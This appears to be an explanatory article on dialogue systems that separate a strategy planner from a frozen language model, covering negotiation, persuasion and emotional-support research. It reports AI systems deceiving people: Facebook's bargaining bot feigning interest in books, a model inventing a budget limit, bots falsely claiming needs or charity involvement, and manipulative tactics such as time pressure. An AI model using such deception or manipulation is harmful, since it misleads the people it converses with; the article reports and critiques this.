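# Separating strategy planning from text generation in goal-oriented dialogue

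## Dialogue strategies, planners and frozen language models

A goal-oriented dialogue system is a computer program that converses with a person to bring about a particular result, such as an agreed price, a gift to charity or a correct answer from a student. *CIMA* (Stasaski, Kao and Hearst, 2020) contrasts such systems with chit-chat systems, which only have to keep a conversation interesting. Some goals, such as booking a restaurant table, are simple to pursue because both sides want the result and the program mostly needs to collect the right details. Bargaining and persuasion are harder because the other party may not want the result and no fixed sequence of steps works on everyone.

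Many recent goal-oriented dialogue systems use a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write fluent replies. Such a model can write fluently without having a plan for the conversation. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, observe that these models are trained to follow users' instructions, so a dialogue system built on one tends to go along with the user when it should be steering the conversation. One remedy is to divide the work between a planner and a generator. The *planner* reads the conversation so far and chooses the next *strategy*, a named move such as "propose a counter price", from a fixed *strategy list*. The *generator* then turns that strategy into a sentence. The generator is usually a *frozen model*, a language model whose weights (the numbers it learned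 in training) stay the same while the planner learns. Many papers call the strategy a "dialogue act" and the planner a "policy".

### One turn of a negotiation

One of the conversations that Deng and colleagues print is about a used mattress, which the seller lists at $150. Their system plays the buyer, with a private target of $135, and a second language model plays the seller. The buyer asks the price and the seller names it. The planner then has to act for the first time, with only those two lines as history.

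The planner, itself a small language model, takes the history as input and returns one of eleven labels, in this case "use comparatives". The label alone is a poor instruction, so the program looks up a fuller one in a table, "Please propose a vague price by using comparatives with existing price." This goes into the generator's prompt (the text to which a language model responds), along with the buyer's role, the item description, the target price, the history and a request for one short sentence. The frozen model, here a 2023 version of ChatGPT, then writes the buyer's line, in which the buyer says the price is more than they can afford and asks whether the seller could lower it. The seller comes down to $145, and the cycle repeats with a longer history. The planner next chooses "disagree with a proposal" three times in a row. The seller drops to $140 and eventually to $137.50, and the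 planner then chooses "agree with the proposal".

The frozen language model still makes some strategic decisions. "Propose a counter price" does not specify the price, so the model chooses it while writing the reply. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used an older design in which the strategy included a number, as in "propose, $50", so the planner made more of the decision.

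The alternative is a single model that chooses a strategy and writes the text at once. Deng and colleagues ran the same mattress case that way, giving the model the buyer's role and target but no strategy. It revealed the $135 budget in its second message and held to that figure until the bargaining ended without a deal. One conversation proves little about which design bargains better, but it does illustrate how they differ in what a reader can examine afterwards. In the planned conversation, a reader can point to the turn at which the buyer switched from refusing to agreeing, and can rerun the conversation with a different choice at that turn. In the unplanned one, the reader has to guess the strategy from the sentences. One reason He and colleagues gave for separating strategies from wording was that strategies are otherwise hard to control and interpret. An intermediate design prompts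 the frozen model to name a strategy before writing the sentence. This makes the choice visible, but no part of the system learns from the outcome.

### Planning as a decision process

Researchers usually state the planner's task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices and sees something of their consequences before each new one. The *state* sₜ is the dialogue history at turn t. Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, include in it the strategies that the system chose earlier, while Deng and colleagues include only the sentences. The *action* aₜ is one strategy from the list. Between one action and the next, the generator writes its sentence and the other party answers, and both lines join the history to make the new state. The *reward* r(sₜ, aₜ) is a number that reflects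 the goal. A policy π gives the probability of choosing each strategy in each state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward:

π* = arg max over π of E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ) ]

Here n is the last turn, and E stands for the average over all the ways in which the conversation might go.

The mattress shows why the total matters. Deng and colleagues assign a small penalty, such as −0.1, to every turn that ends without a result. For a deal, the reward is the *sale-to-list ratio*:

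(deal price − seller's target price) / (buyer's target price − seller's target price)

At $137.50, the ratio is (137.50 − 150) / (135 − 150) = −12.50 / −15, or 0.83. Four of the planner's five choices did not end the bargaining, and each incurred a penalty of 0.10, so the total is 0.83 − 0.40 = 0.43. Deng and colleagues also discount rewards over time, but this hardly changes the sum. Had the buyer accepted $145 at the second choice, the ratio would have been 0.33 and the total 0.23, so holding out earned a higher total despite three more penalties.

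A planner can learn its policy from many practice conversations, as Deng and colleagues' plug-in planner PPDPP does. It can also use *tree search*, as Yu and colleagues' planner does, to simulate many possible continuations at each turn and compare their results.

The history is only a partial record of the situation. Two sellers may have written identical lines and yet have different lowest prices in mind. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, therefore treat the other party's beliefs and intentions as hidden from the system. They also object to making the strategy the whole of the action, since a label cannot distinguish a tactful refusal from a curt one. Their action is a pair, a strategy k and an utterance u, and they divide the credit for a turn between the two:

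Q(x, k, u) − V(x) = [U(x, k) − V(x)] + [Q(x, k, u) − U(x, k)]

V is the expected final result in situation x before the system chooses anything, U is the expected result once it has chosen a strategy, and Q is the expected result once it has also chosen the words. The first bracket is the strategy's contribution, and the second is the wording's. When Ma and colleagues trained their system with one shared estimate instead of separate ones, its average bargaining score fell from 0.491 to 0.389. This suggests, though only indirectly, that the words chosen under a strategy label have effects of their own, large enough to be worth training for.

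### Test sets and measures

Most of the research draws on four collections of conversations, all between crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay.

For CraigslistBargain, He and colleagues had one worker play the seller and another the buyer of an item from a real advertisement on the classifieds site Craigslist. The buyer's private target was 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the listed price. The collection has 6,682 dialogues.

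*Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) introduced PersuasionForGood, a dataset of 1,017 dialogues in which one worker tries to persuade another to give part of the task payment to the charity Save the Children. The researchers labelled 300 of the dialogues with ten persuasion strategies, including "logical appeal" and "foot-in-the-door" (a small request followed by a larger one). Unlike negotiation, where two sides seek an agreement, this task involves changing only one person's mind.

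*Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced ESConv, a dataset of conversations between people in distress and supporters. Supporters first picked one of eight strategies, such as "reflection of feelings" ("I understand how anxious you are") or "providing suggestions", and then wrote a message to fit it, which is the order that a planner and a generator follow. Only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed the training for the supporter's role, but *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) cautions that they were trained peers, not professional counsellors. One of the eight strategies, self-disclosure, is common among peers but professional norms discourage it, so a planner that imitates these supporters will learn to use it too.

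CIMA is a tutoring dataset in which a student translates English phrases into Italian. The tutor may give a hint, ask an open-ended question, correct a mistake, confirm an answer or do something else. The tutors did not need to know Italian because their screens showed the vocabulary and grammar for each exercise.

A planner can learn from the labelled dialogues by imitation. For testing, researchers usually keep only the background of each case, such as the item and the two target prices, and have the system hold a new conversation. A language model called a *user simulator* plays the seller or the person in distress. Another language model, the *judge model*, determines from the conversation whether the system has reached its goal.

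Three measures summarise the results. The *success rate* is the share of conversations that reach the goal within a turn limit, which Deng and colleagues set at eight. *Average turns* measures how quickly they get there, so lower is better. In bargaining, any deal counts as a success, so a buyer who always accepts the first price gets a perfect success rate in very few turns but gains nothing. Bargaining studies therefore add the *sale-to-list ratio*.

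That ratio is the buyer's saving divided by the gap between the list price and the buyer's target price. Despite its name, it is neither the sale price divided by the list price nor a discount. The $12.50 saving on the mattress scored 0.83 because the buyer's target was 90 per cent of the list price. With a target of 50 per cent, or $75, the same saving would have scored 12.50 / 75, or 0.17. A conversation without a deal scores 0, the same as paying full price, so an average ratio mixes how often the buyer got a deal with how good the deals were. A price below the buyer's target gives a ratio above 1, which Ma and colleagues cap at 1 in their main score.

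Success rates among the better planners are now so close to 100 per cent that they no longer distinguish them well on their own. *UP-NRPA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 per cent success on ESConv. On CraigslistBargain, one of its two generators also reaches 100 per cent, at an average ratio of 0.69, while the other closes 98 per cent of deals at a much better ratio of 0.91. All these results were obtained with simulated users.

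The advantage of a separate planner may also be shrinking as language models improve. In bargaining, Deng and colleagues measured an average ratio of 0.34 for PPDPP and 0.16 for plain prompting without a strategy, using the ChatGPT of 2023. Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with GPT-5.5 as the generator and measured 0.489 for PPDPP and 0.484 for plain prompting, a negligible difference over 100 test cases. On emotional support and persuasion, PPDPP scored slightly below plain prompting. The two studies used different simulators, so their absolute scores are not comparable, but the gap within each study is informative. If a strong model bargains about as well without a planner, the case for having one depends more on control and inspection.

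### Persuasion by reasons and manipulation

Inspection matters because these systems try to change what people believe or do, and some ways of doing that are objectionable. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of persuasive output, both likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to undermine the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making. Deception, the planting of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. A *manipulative tactic* is a move that works by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting a person instead of giving reasons.

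Neither definition requires proof of what the system intended, which makes both easier to apply to a program. They also don't depend on the outcome. Honest reasons can lead to harm, for example when someone persuades a parent to serve a nutritious meal and neither knows the child is allergic to it. On this account, manipulation does some harm even if the result is good, because it bypasses or overrides the person's own judgement.

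El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same conversation. Strategy lists have the same problem. In PersuasionForGood, "logical appeal" seems safe, but "emotion appeal" covers both moving stories and deliberate attempts to arouse anger or guilt. One of Wang and colleagues' examples is "This should make you mad and want to help." El-Sayed and colleagues list stirring up negative emotions as a manipulative strategy, though they accept that relevant emotion has a place in sound reasoning. The label "credibility appeal" applies both when the generator cites the charity's real record, which is evidence, and when it invents one, which is deception.

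The mattress conversation contains a small instance of the problem. Given the label "disagree with a proposal" for the third time, the frozen model wrote that $135 was the most the buyer could pay. The buyer's instructions gave $135 as a target price and set no maximum. The seller mentioned the buyer's "budget constraints" when lowering the price to $137.50, and the buyer accepted one turn after claiming the $135 limit. People who haggle expect some bluffing, so it is debatable whether this undermined the seller's judgement enough to count as manipulation. It was still a misrepresentation, and the model produced it while following a label that nobody would think of banning.

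An outside auditor or regulator could read the system's list of strategies before it talks to anyone and remove "emotion appeal". They could also count how often the planner chose each strategy in logs of past conversations. A model that chooses a strategy and writes the text in one step has no such list or log. But the false statement about the budget came with a refusal, and refusal can't be removed from the list because a buyer must be able to refuse an offer. How much of what such a system does to a person can an outsider check or forbid through its choice of strategy, and how much depends on the wording?

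## The 2018 negotiation experiment that separated strategy from wording

He and colleagues separated strategy from wording for control, and also because negotiation bots that learned word by word from reward tended to stop producing coherent English.

### Rewarding every word

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, had built a negotiation bot at Facebook for a simple game in which two players divide between five and seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points, and both score zero if they don't agree. The researchers paid crowdworkers to play 5,808 games and trained a neural network to imitate them. The network was fluent but too willing to compromise, and it wrote its messages word by word, with no separate step for deciding what to propose.

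To make the bot bargain harder, researchers at Facebook had it practise against a copy of itself and used its score as the reward. *Deal or no deal?*, the company's announcement of the work, describes imitation as teaching the network how language maps to meaning and reward as helping it choose what to say. But the same weights did both jobs. After each game, the training rule credited every word the bot had written with the final score, measured against the average of earlier games. If "I need the hats and you can have the rest" led to a good deal, the update made "and" and "the" more likely along with "hats". The score did not depend on grammar, so the reward did nothing to keep the bot's sentences grammatical.

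When both copies learned at once, their messages drifted away from English. Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017) printed a sample in which one bot wrote "i can i i everything else" and the other answered "balls have zero to me to me to me". Kahn (2026) writes in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* that the researchers changed the training because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and that some newspapers were wrong to report that Facebook had shut the bots down out of fear.

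To limit damage to the model's English, Lewis and colleagues kept the practice partner fixed and followed every four reward updates with one that trained the model to imitate human dialogues. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts real human messages, then rose only modestly, from 5.47 to 5.86. Some of that rise may reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse English.

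The bots still bargained in ways that people disliked. They repeatedly rephrased the same demand and sometimes said "I agree" before making a counter-offer. The most aggressive version also planned ahead by drafting ten candidate messages, simulating five continuations of each and sending the one with the best average score. It reached agreement with its simulated partner in 94.4 per cent of games but with people in only 57.2 per cent, as people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The bot that only imitated reached agreement with people in 76.5 per cent of games.

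The reward also led the bot to deceive, though nobody had programmed it to. In one game only the hats had value to the bot, but it first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it presented giving up the books as a concession, kept the hats and scored the full 10 points.

### A parser, a manager and a generator

He et al. did not use the reward to train the wording. Their system has a *parser*, which translates each incoming sentence into a strategy label, a planner called the *manager*, and a generator. Older dialogue systems used a similar pipeline, but their labels captured the full meaning of a sentence, while these record only the rough move and its number, as in `propose(150)`.

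The parser checks each sentence against an ordered list of hand-written rules and returns the first match. A sentence that starts with "what" or "do" is labeled "inquire", and a reply to a question is labeled "inform". The first price is labeled "propose", a new price "counter" and a repeated offer "insist". A sentence that fits no rule is labeled "unknown". The only part of the parser learned from data is a list of words that tend to occur next to prices.

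Such rules miss a lot of detail. The label "inform" does not record what the answer was, and in the game with books and hats, "propose" covers every division of the items. The feigned interest in the books would therefore probably look like two ordinary proposals.

The manager is a neural network that takes as input the strategies used so far and the facts of the case, but not the sentences themselves. It therefore may not distinguish a seller who argues well for a price from one who merely names it. But it also has little to learn, because its vocabulary consists of fewer than ten kinds of move and a set of rounded prices, whereas the CraigslistBargain dialogues contain 13,928 distinct words. Reward training that goes badly can produce a poor sequence of moves, but not broken English.

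The generator retrieves a sentence that a crowdworker wrote in a similar situation and changes the price. Reward training does not alter the generator, just as it does not alter the frozen language model in later systems.

### From the buyer's offer to the seller's reply

One CraigslistBargain dialogue is about a television listed at $275. The buyer says the price is a little high for a ten-year-old set and asks, "How about 150?" Suppose the system is the seller.

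The parser first has to recognise 150 as a price. It counts a number without a dollar sign as a price if the words on either side also appear beside prices in the training dialogues and the number is at most one and a half times the list price. Because the buyer has made no earlier offer, the parser labels the message propose(150). The complaint about the television's age is not part of the label, so it does not reach the manager.

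The manager puts prices on a common scale, so it can apply what it learns to items as different as a phone and a flat. On the seller's scale, the list price is 1 and the bottom line, which He and colleagues set at 70 per cent of the list price, is 0. Here the list price is $275 and the bottom line is $192.50, so the buyer's offer of $150 comes to (150 − 192.50) / (275 − 192.50), or −0.52. After two greetings, a question, an answer and this offer, the manager might choose "counter" at 0.64. That converts to 192.50 + 0.64 × 82.50, or about $245, the price the human seller in the dialogue asked for.

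The generator then collects training replies in which a "counter" answered a "propose". It ranks each reply by how closely the sentence it answered resembles the buyer's sentence, giving rare words more weight. It then picks one of the top few at random, favouring replies whose word sequences are common in the dialogues. Each stored reply has a gap for the price, which the generator fills in, so the seller might say "How about $245?"

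Retrieved sentences can also contain claims that nobody checked. In a test chat about a fitness tracker, the bot told the seller "i really need one", which was false because the bot is a program. The human dialogues also contain appeals to sympathy, such as a buyer wanting the item for a very sick mother. The parser has no rule for identifying such appeals, so it could give one an ordinary label and the generator could then reuse it.

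### Training by imitation and by reward

The manager first learns by imitation. The parser converts the human dialogues into sequences of strategies, and the network learns to predict the next one. It then practises for 5,000 conversations against a fixed partner that has also learned from the human dialogues. After each conversation, a method called policy gradient adjusts its weights θ:

θ ← θ + η · Σᵢ ∇θ log pθ(aᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, c) · (r − b)

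Here aᵢ is one item of the manager's output, either the name of a move or a price, and c is the facts of the case. The gradient ∇θ log pθ is the direction to shift the weights to make that item more likely. The reward for the conversation is r, the average of earlier rewards is b, and η sets the size of the step. The update makes every choice the manager made more likely if r is above b, and less likely if r is below it. (He and colleagues print a minus sign before the sum, but raising the reward requires a plus.) Lewis and colleagues used the same method, but their aᵢ was a word.

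They tried three rewards, each of which becomes −1 if the two sides fail to agree:

- *Utility* measures how good the price is for the bot. It is 1 for a buyer at the buyer's target price, 1 for a seller at the list price, and 0 for both halfway between. The television's halfway point is $233.50, as the buyer's target was $192. The two people settled at $225, which gives the buyer about 0.2 and the seller about −0.2.
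- *Fairness* is the gap between the two utilities, counted as a negative number, so an even split scores 0 and the television deal about −0.4.
- *Length* is the number of messages, which rewards the bot for keeping the conversation going.

### Tests with people

He et al. put nine bots online and paired crowdworkers at random with a bot or another worker. The workers then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well their partner had shown reasonable human behaviour. The table gives the results on CraigslistBargain. "Word-level" bots write word by word, and "strategy-level" bots use the three-part design. Utility and fairness are averages over completed deals.

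| Partner | Human-likeness | Agreement | Utility | Fairness | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.3 | 91% | −0.07 | −0.14 | 10.2 |
| Word-level, imitation | 3.0 | 75% | −0.32 | −0.64 | 7.8 |
| Strategy-level, imitation | 3.3 | 84% | 0.06 | −0.12 | 14.0 |
| Strategy-level, price rules | 3.6 | 75% | 0.23 | −0.46 | 11.4 |
| Word-level, utility reward | 1.7 | 31% | 1.00 | −2.00 | 2.5 |
| Strategy-level, utility reward | 2.8 | 22% | 1.00 | −2.00 | 6.7 |
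| Word-level, fairness reward | 1.8 | 75% | −0.62 | −1.24 | 9.4 |
| Strategy-level, fairness reward | 3.0 | 68% | −0.28 | −0.56 | 7.1 |
| Word-level, length reward | 1.9 | 85% | −0.79 | −1.58 | 13.8 |
| Strategy-level, length reward | 3.0 | 40% | 0.89 | −1.78 | 11.8 |

With imitation alone, the two designs seemed about equally human, as their scores of 3.0 and 3.3 were not significantly different. The strategy-level bot came closer to humans on utility, fairness and agreement, and the word-level bot came closer on length. According to the paper's text, the word-level bot also came closer on utility, but the paper's figures contradict this. The word-level bot gave in quickly, probably because phrases such as "deal" and "I can do that" are common in negotiations.

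After training with reward, all three word-level bots scored below 2 for human-likeness, while the strategy-level bots lost some human-likeness but stayed between 2.8 and 3.0. The word-level bots scored low because they repeated themselves in their chats with workers. Each bot's three most common sentences made up 81.6 per cent of everything the utility bot wrote, and 100 per cent for the fairness and length bots. The utility bot nearly always opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. The length bot, acting as a buyer, told the seller of a fitness tracker that "it's in good condition condition".

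It is less clear whether the strategy-level bots achieved their goals. He and colleagues conclude that they did, but two of the three rewards did not produce the intended result with people. The length bot's chats were shorter than those of the bot that only imitated, and the fairness bot's deals were less fair than the imitation bot's, at −0.56 against −0.12. The rewards did change how the bots bargained. As a buyer, the length bot asked questions in 42.4 per cent of its messages, against 30.2 per cent for the other models.

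The comparison also puts word-level training at some disadvantage. In the game with books and hats, He and colleagues ran the word-level bot without the regular imitation updates that Lewis and colleagues had used to protect its English, and they describe no such updates for CraigslistBargain. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) offers a comparison with a word-level bot that did get such updates. Its bot first picks one of 50 codes, learned from how messages affect the rest of the conversation, and then writes a sentence to fit. Reward training changes only the part that picks the code. People rated this bot's language 3.60 out of 5, barely above the 3.52 they gave a reward-trained word-level bot. It improved more on repetition, repeating a message in 1 per cent of practice conversations, against 12 per cent for a word-level bot with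 the imitation updates.

Separation therefore seems to help even when the competing model is well protected, though less than the CraigslistBargain scores suggest. However, the codes have no names, so a developer has to guess what a code means from the sentences it produces and cannot easily write a rule about it.

### Refusing to compromise

The strategy-level utility bot got its target price in every deal it closed, but it closed only 22 per cent of them, fewer than its word-level counterpart. It had learned to make an offer and insist on it. He et al. attribute this to the practice partner, which often gave in after a few turns, so insisting worked better in training than it did with people. Planners that practise against today's language models face a related problem.

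Training the bot to raise its reward lowered that reward in negotiations with people. Counting each failed negotiation as −1, as in training, the bot averaged 0.22 × 1 − 0.78 × 1 = −0.56, while the strategy-level bot that only imitated people averaged 0.84 × 0.06 − 0.16 × 1 = −0.11. Protecting the wording from this training could not prevent the drop, because the fault was in the choice of moves.

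Named moves made the fault easy to correct by hand. In a hybrid version, a learned model chose the kind of move, but fixed rules handled the price. Every counter-offer was the midpoint between the two sides' current prices. The bot rejected any offer worse than its bottom line and accepted any other. As the seller of the television, it would answer $150 with $212.50, then answer $180 with $196.25.

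People rated this bot 3.6 for human-likeness, the highest of the nine, and reached agreement with it in 75 per cent of chats. Its average utility on completed deals was 0.23, which gives an average reward of about −0.08 when failed negotiations are included. That is only slightly better than imitation alone, which got worse prices but more agreements. The hybrid also used a simpler model to choose its moves, so the price rules may not account for all of the improvement.

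In the game with books and hats, the bot followed rules to estimate the other player's values and concede the item worth least to itself relative to its worth to that player. It scored 4.2 for human-likeness and reached agreement 72 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 and 38 per cent for the strategy-level utility bot.

The split-the-difference rule takes a few lines of code because the strategy includes the price. A planner like Deng and colleagues' leaves the price to the frozen model, so a developer who wanted to guarantee a particular price would have to put it in the prompt and then check that the sentence contained it.

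## Where the list of strategies comes from

A planner can choose only strategies on its list. The 2018 negotiation bots had fewer than ten kinds of move because their parser had rules only for those. Suppose a buyer's best move is to offer to collect the item the same day. If no strategy on the list covers that offer, reward training cannot teach the planner to make it. The frozen model may still add the offer while writing a sentence, but the planner did not choose it and no label records it.

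Developers have taken their lists of strategies from experts, theories of persuasion and transcripts of past conversations. Some have instead trained the planner to output a vector that doesn't correspond to any named strategy.

### Lists written by experts

Deng and colleagues use strategies that experts in each field defined in advance:

| Task | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Negotiation (11) | greetings; asking or answering a question; asking for confirmation, giving it or denying it; naming a first price or a counter price; using comparatives; accepting or rejecting a proposal |
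| Emotional support (8) | question, self-disclosure, affirmation and reassurance, providing suggestions, reflection of feelings, information, restatement or paraphrasing, others |
| Tutoring (5) | hint, open-ended question, correction, confirmation, others |

The negotiation strategies come from 15 labels that other researchers devised in 2021 for CraigslistBargain. Deng and colleagues left out the four that end the bargaining.

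The generator's instruction for "hint" is "The Teacher provides knowledge to the Student via a hint." The generator has to come up with the hint itself, and a separate line of the prompt forbids it from giving away the answer.

Such a list is quick to read, and its gaps are easy to see. Six of the eleven negotiation strategies are greetings, questions and answers, and the other five concern the price. None covers offering cash or same-day collection. The other two lists include an "others" strategy for whatever the experts did not name, with an instruction only to chat.

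### Lists widened from theory

PersuasionForGood's ten strategies leave out many techniques that psychologists have studied and salespeople use every day. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (Nozue, Nakano and colleagues, 2026) expands the ten to 31, in seven groups. "Door in the face" (making a large request that the person will probably refuse, then the smaller one really wanted) and "reciprocity" (giving something first so that the person feels obliged) come from social psychology, while "framing", "scarcity" and "time pressure" come from behavioural economics. The list also draws on a theory of communication that distinguishes a central route to persuasion, in which people weigh arguments, from a peripheral one, in which emotion or popularity sways them quickly. The researchers used language models, including ChatGPT-o1-pro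 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to draw up the list, so it is not purely the work of experts.

In their system, GPT-4o reads the list in its prompt, analyses the conversation, names a strategy and writes the line, without a separate planner. Another copy of GPT-4o played the potential donor, with a persona based on a real participant in PersuasionForGood. The potential donors started at one of five levels of willingness, from "very keen" to "explicit non-donor". A conversation succeeded if a judge model found a clear intention to donate within ten turns.

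Nozue and colleagues ran 300 conversations with each version of the system, first in Japanese and then in English. The English percentages here come from their counts of how people's intentions changed.

| List in the prompt | Success, Japanese | Explicit non-donors only, Japanese | Success, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 8.1% | 43.7% |
| 10 strategies, labels only | 76.0% | 33.9% | 51.3% |
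| 10 strategies with descriptions | 70.7% | 24.2% | 43.7% |
| 31 strategies, labels only | 83.0% | 46.8% | 51.0% |
| 31 strategies with descriptions | 83.3% | 50.0% | 60.3% |

In Japanese, the longer list raised success by seven points even without descriptions, but in English the extra labels made a difference only with descriptions. Descriptions made the ten-strategy version worse in both languages. Nozue and colleagues suspect that the model treated them as noise because nobody had adapted them for a dialogue system. Part of the longer list's advantage may therefore come from better descriptions rather than more strategies.

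The model also made little use of the added strategies. In Japanese, about nine in ten of its turns with the full 31-strategy prompt used a strategy that was already among the original ten under the same or a similar name. "Emotion appeal" and "foot in the door" together made up 49 per cent of turns, while "time pressure" made up 1.6 per cent and "scarcity" 1.3 per cent. The bigger change was in how the model used the old strategies. Emotion appeals fell from 49 per cent of turns in the version with ten bare labels to 25 per cent, and logical appeals rose from 4 to 13 per cent. That shift can't be the whole explanation, because the ten-strategy version with descriptions also made far fewer emotion appeals and succeeded less often.

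Two human annotators compared conversations from the 31-strategy version with ones from the ten-label version. They judged the 31-strategy conversations more persuasive in 72.5 per cent of comparisons and less persuasive in 18.7 per cent. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.375, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also only read the conversations and were not themselves asked for money.

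The advantage was smaller outside charity. On 1,000 single replies from DailyPersuasion, a collection of model-written scenarios in 35 fields, a judge model preferred the reply from the version with the longer list in 35.1 per cent of cases and the reply from the ten-label version in 25.7 per cent. But on opening turns, the longer-list version lost about twice as often as it won. It nearly always opened with a question, even when the scenario already contained the answer.

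Some of the strategies could lead the model to make false statements. "Time pressure" is described as "Set deadlines to encourage quicker decision-making", but the prompt mentions no deadline for donating, so the model would have to invent one. In "self-modeling", one of the original ten strategies, persuaders say that they will donate too, which is fine for a crowdworker but almost certainly false for a program. The ten-label version selected it in 12.3 per cent of its English turns. Nozue and colleagues accept that "emotion appeal" and "time pressure" can cause anxiety or stress, and argue against using such strategies without restrictions.

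### Lists extracted from transcripts

Writing a list of strategies by hand takes time, and each new task needs a new list. *METRO* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracts strategies automatically from transcripts of human conversations, using the PersuasionForGood and CraigslistBargain datasets.

METRO begins with *extraction*, in which a language model labels each message from the persuader or buyer with a strategy. If experts have already written a list of strategies for the task, the model picks the labels from it. Otherwise, the model generates a list from a description of the task.

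In the next step, *expansion*, GPT-4.1 mini reads the other person's reply and judges five times whether the message made things better, worse or neither, with the majority deciding. The model then writes a new rule beginning with "When", which recommends what the message did if it helped and warns against it otherwise. In one bargaining example, the seller had signalled that the price was firm, and the buyer's successful reply led to the advice "do offer concrete concessions (e.g., immediate pickup or convenient payment)". When a buyer merely repeated a lower price, the model wrote a warning against doing that. Expansion can therefore add a move missing from the eleven expert strategies, although the evidence for it may be a single reply and a language model's opinion of that reply.

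A rule is useful only if METRO can detect when it applies, and two conversations rarely reach the same point in the same words. Yang and colleagues therefore *cluster* the dialogue states. Another model converts the conversation up to each point in each transcript into 1,024 numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. A standard algorithm, K-means, sorts these points into 150 groups for persuasion and 80 for bargaining. The centre of each group represents one dialogue state.

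METRO then builds a *tree of moves* for each state. It collects every move that the persuaders or buyers in that group made next, up to the end of their conversations, and merges sequences that start the same way. The tree uses the labels from the extraction step rather than the new rules, so every path is one that somebody took.

To decide which paths are worth following, METRO assigns a value to each move u in the tree:

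v = r − 0.2 · (t + 1) / N

V(u) = average of v · 0.9ᵏ over all conversations that passed through u

S(u) = p(u) + 0.2 · V(u) + 0.05 · log(1 + n(u))

Here r is the final result of a conversation (0 for a failure), t is the turn at which the path starts, N is the number of turns in the conversation, k is how many moves deep u is in the tree, and n(u) is the number of conversations that passed through u. The largest part of the score is usually p(u), the Wilson lower bound, which is a cautious estimate of the success rate that is lower when there are few cases. A path's value is the sum of its moves' scores, and METRO keeps only the best paths.

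In one of the persuasion trees, nine of the eleven conversations that continued with a credibility appeal succeeded, which gives a lower bound of 0.52 on the success rate. Four of the eleven went on to information about donating and then an emotional appeal. All four succeeded, but their lower bound is slightly lower, at 0.51, because the estimate is more cautious with fewer cases. Asking straight away how much the person wanted to give worked in one of nine cases.

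These figures show which moves came before a donation, but those moves may not have caused it. A persuader might save the emotional appeal for someone who is already leaning towards donating. The appeal would then get a high value even if it had no effect.

In a live conversation, METRO finds the state closest to the current one. It retrieves the best path from that state's tree and the five rules that best fit the other person's last message. A language model condenses these into one suggestion for the next message and one for the longer term, such as building trust before asking for money. The generator uses both to write a reply. METRO needs no planner training, and in its paper's simulated tests it had higher success rates than planners with expert lists.

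Every step is automatic, and no one has to review the new strategies before the system uses them. One published example of METRO's longer-term advice, for a conversation that had ended abruptly, is to build a "stronger emotional connection" by sharing "more personal stories". A reviewer might ask whether the system should press someone who is leaving, and where a program would get personal stories. In a sample conversation, METRO's persuader claimed to have "been involved in supporting Save the Children" before telling a touching story, and the other person eventually agreed to donate 70 cents.

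The strategies can only be as good as the conversations they come from. Yang and colleagues extracted bargaining strategies from 500 well-conducted human dialogues, 500 poor ones and 500 written by GPT-5. The success rate was 44.0 per cent with strategies from the good human dialogues, 31.5 per cent with those from the poor ones and 50.0 per cent with those from GPT-5's, though the good human dialogues led to slightly better deals than GPT-5's. They point out that even the good human dialogues came from crowdworkers, not professional negotiators.

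Kim and colleagues' 2025 system, PRINCIPLES, derives its strategies from practice conversations between language models, so it does not need human transcripts. According to *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026), the system summarises the results of these conversations as rules of the form "When ..., you should ..., rather than ..., because ...". These rules are in plain English, but they may describe strategies that no human negotiator or counsellor has tried.

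### Actions without names

A person or a language model must be able to put each of these strategies into words, but a planner can also learn choices that have no names. *Latent Intention Dialogue Models* (2017) introduced an early version of this, in which a network learned its own set of intentions from dialogue data and then used a reward to revise how it chose among them. Yarats and Lewis's 50 numbered codes are another example.

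He, Liao and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to frozen language models in *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues*. They argue that expert lists are coarse, ignore context and may be incomplete. Their system, LDPP, compresses each message in a human dialogue into a blend of learned vectors (rows of numbers). Training adjusts the vectors until the frozen model can reconstruct the message from the blend and the earlier conversation. The planner then learns which blend to choose. Because LDPP can mix its vectors in any proportion, it is not limited to a fixed number of moves.

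Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dialogue Action Tokens*, do without human dialogues as well. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a vector. Their planner, a small neural network, outputs 64 numbers at each turn. A matrix expands these into two artificial tokens, which go in front of the conversation and influence what the frozen model writes next. The two tokens do not correspond to any words. The model's nth message is:

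qₙ ~ f( · | π(g(e)) W ‖ e )

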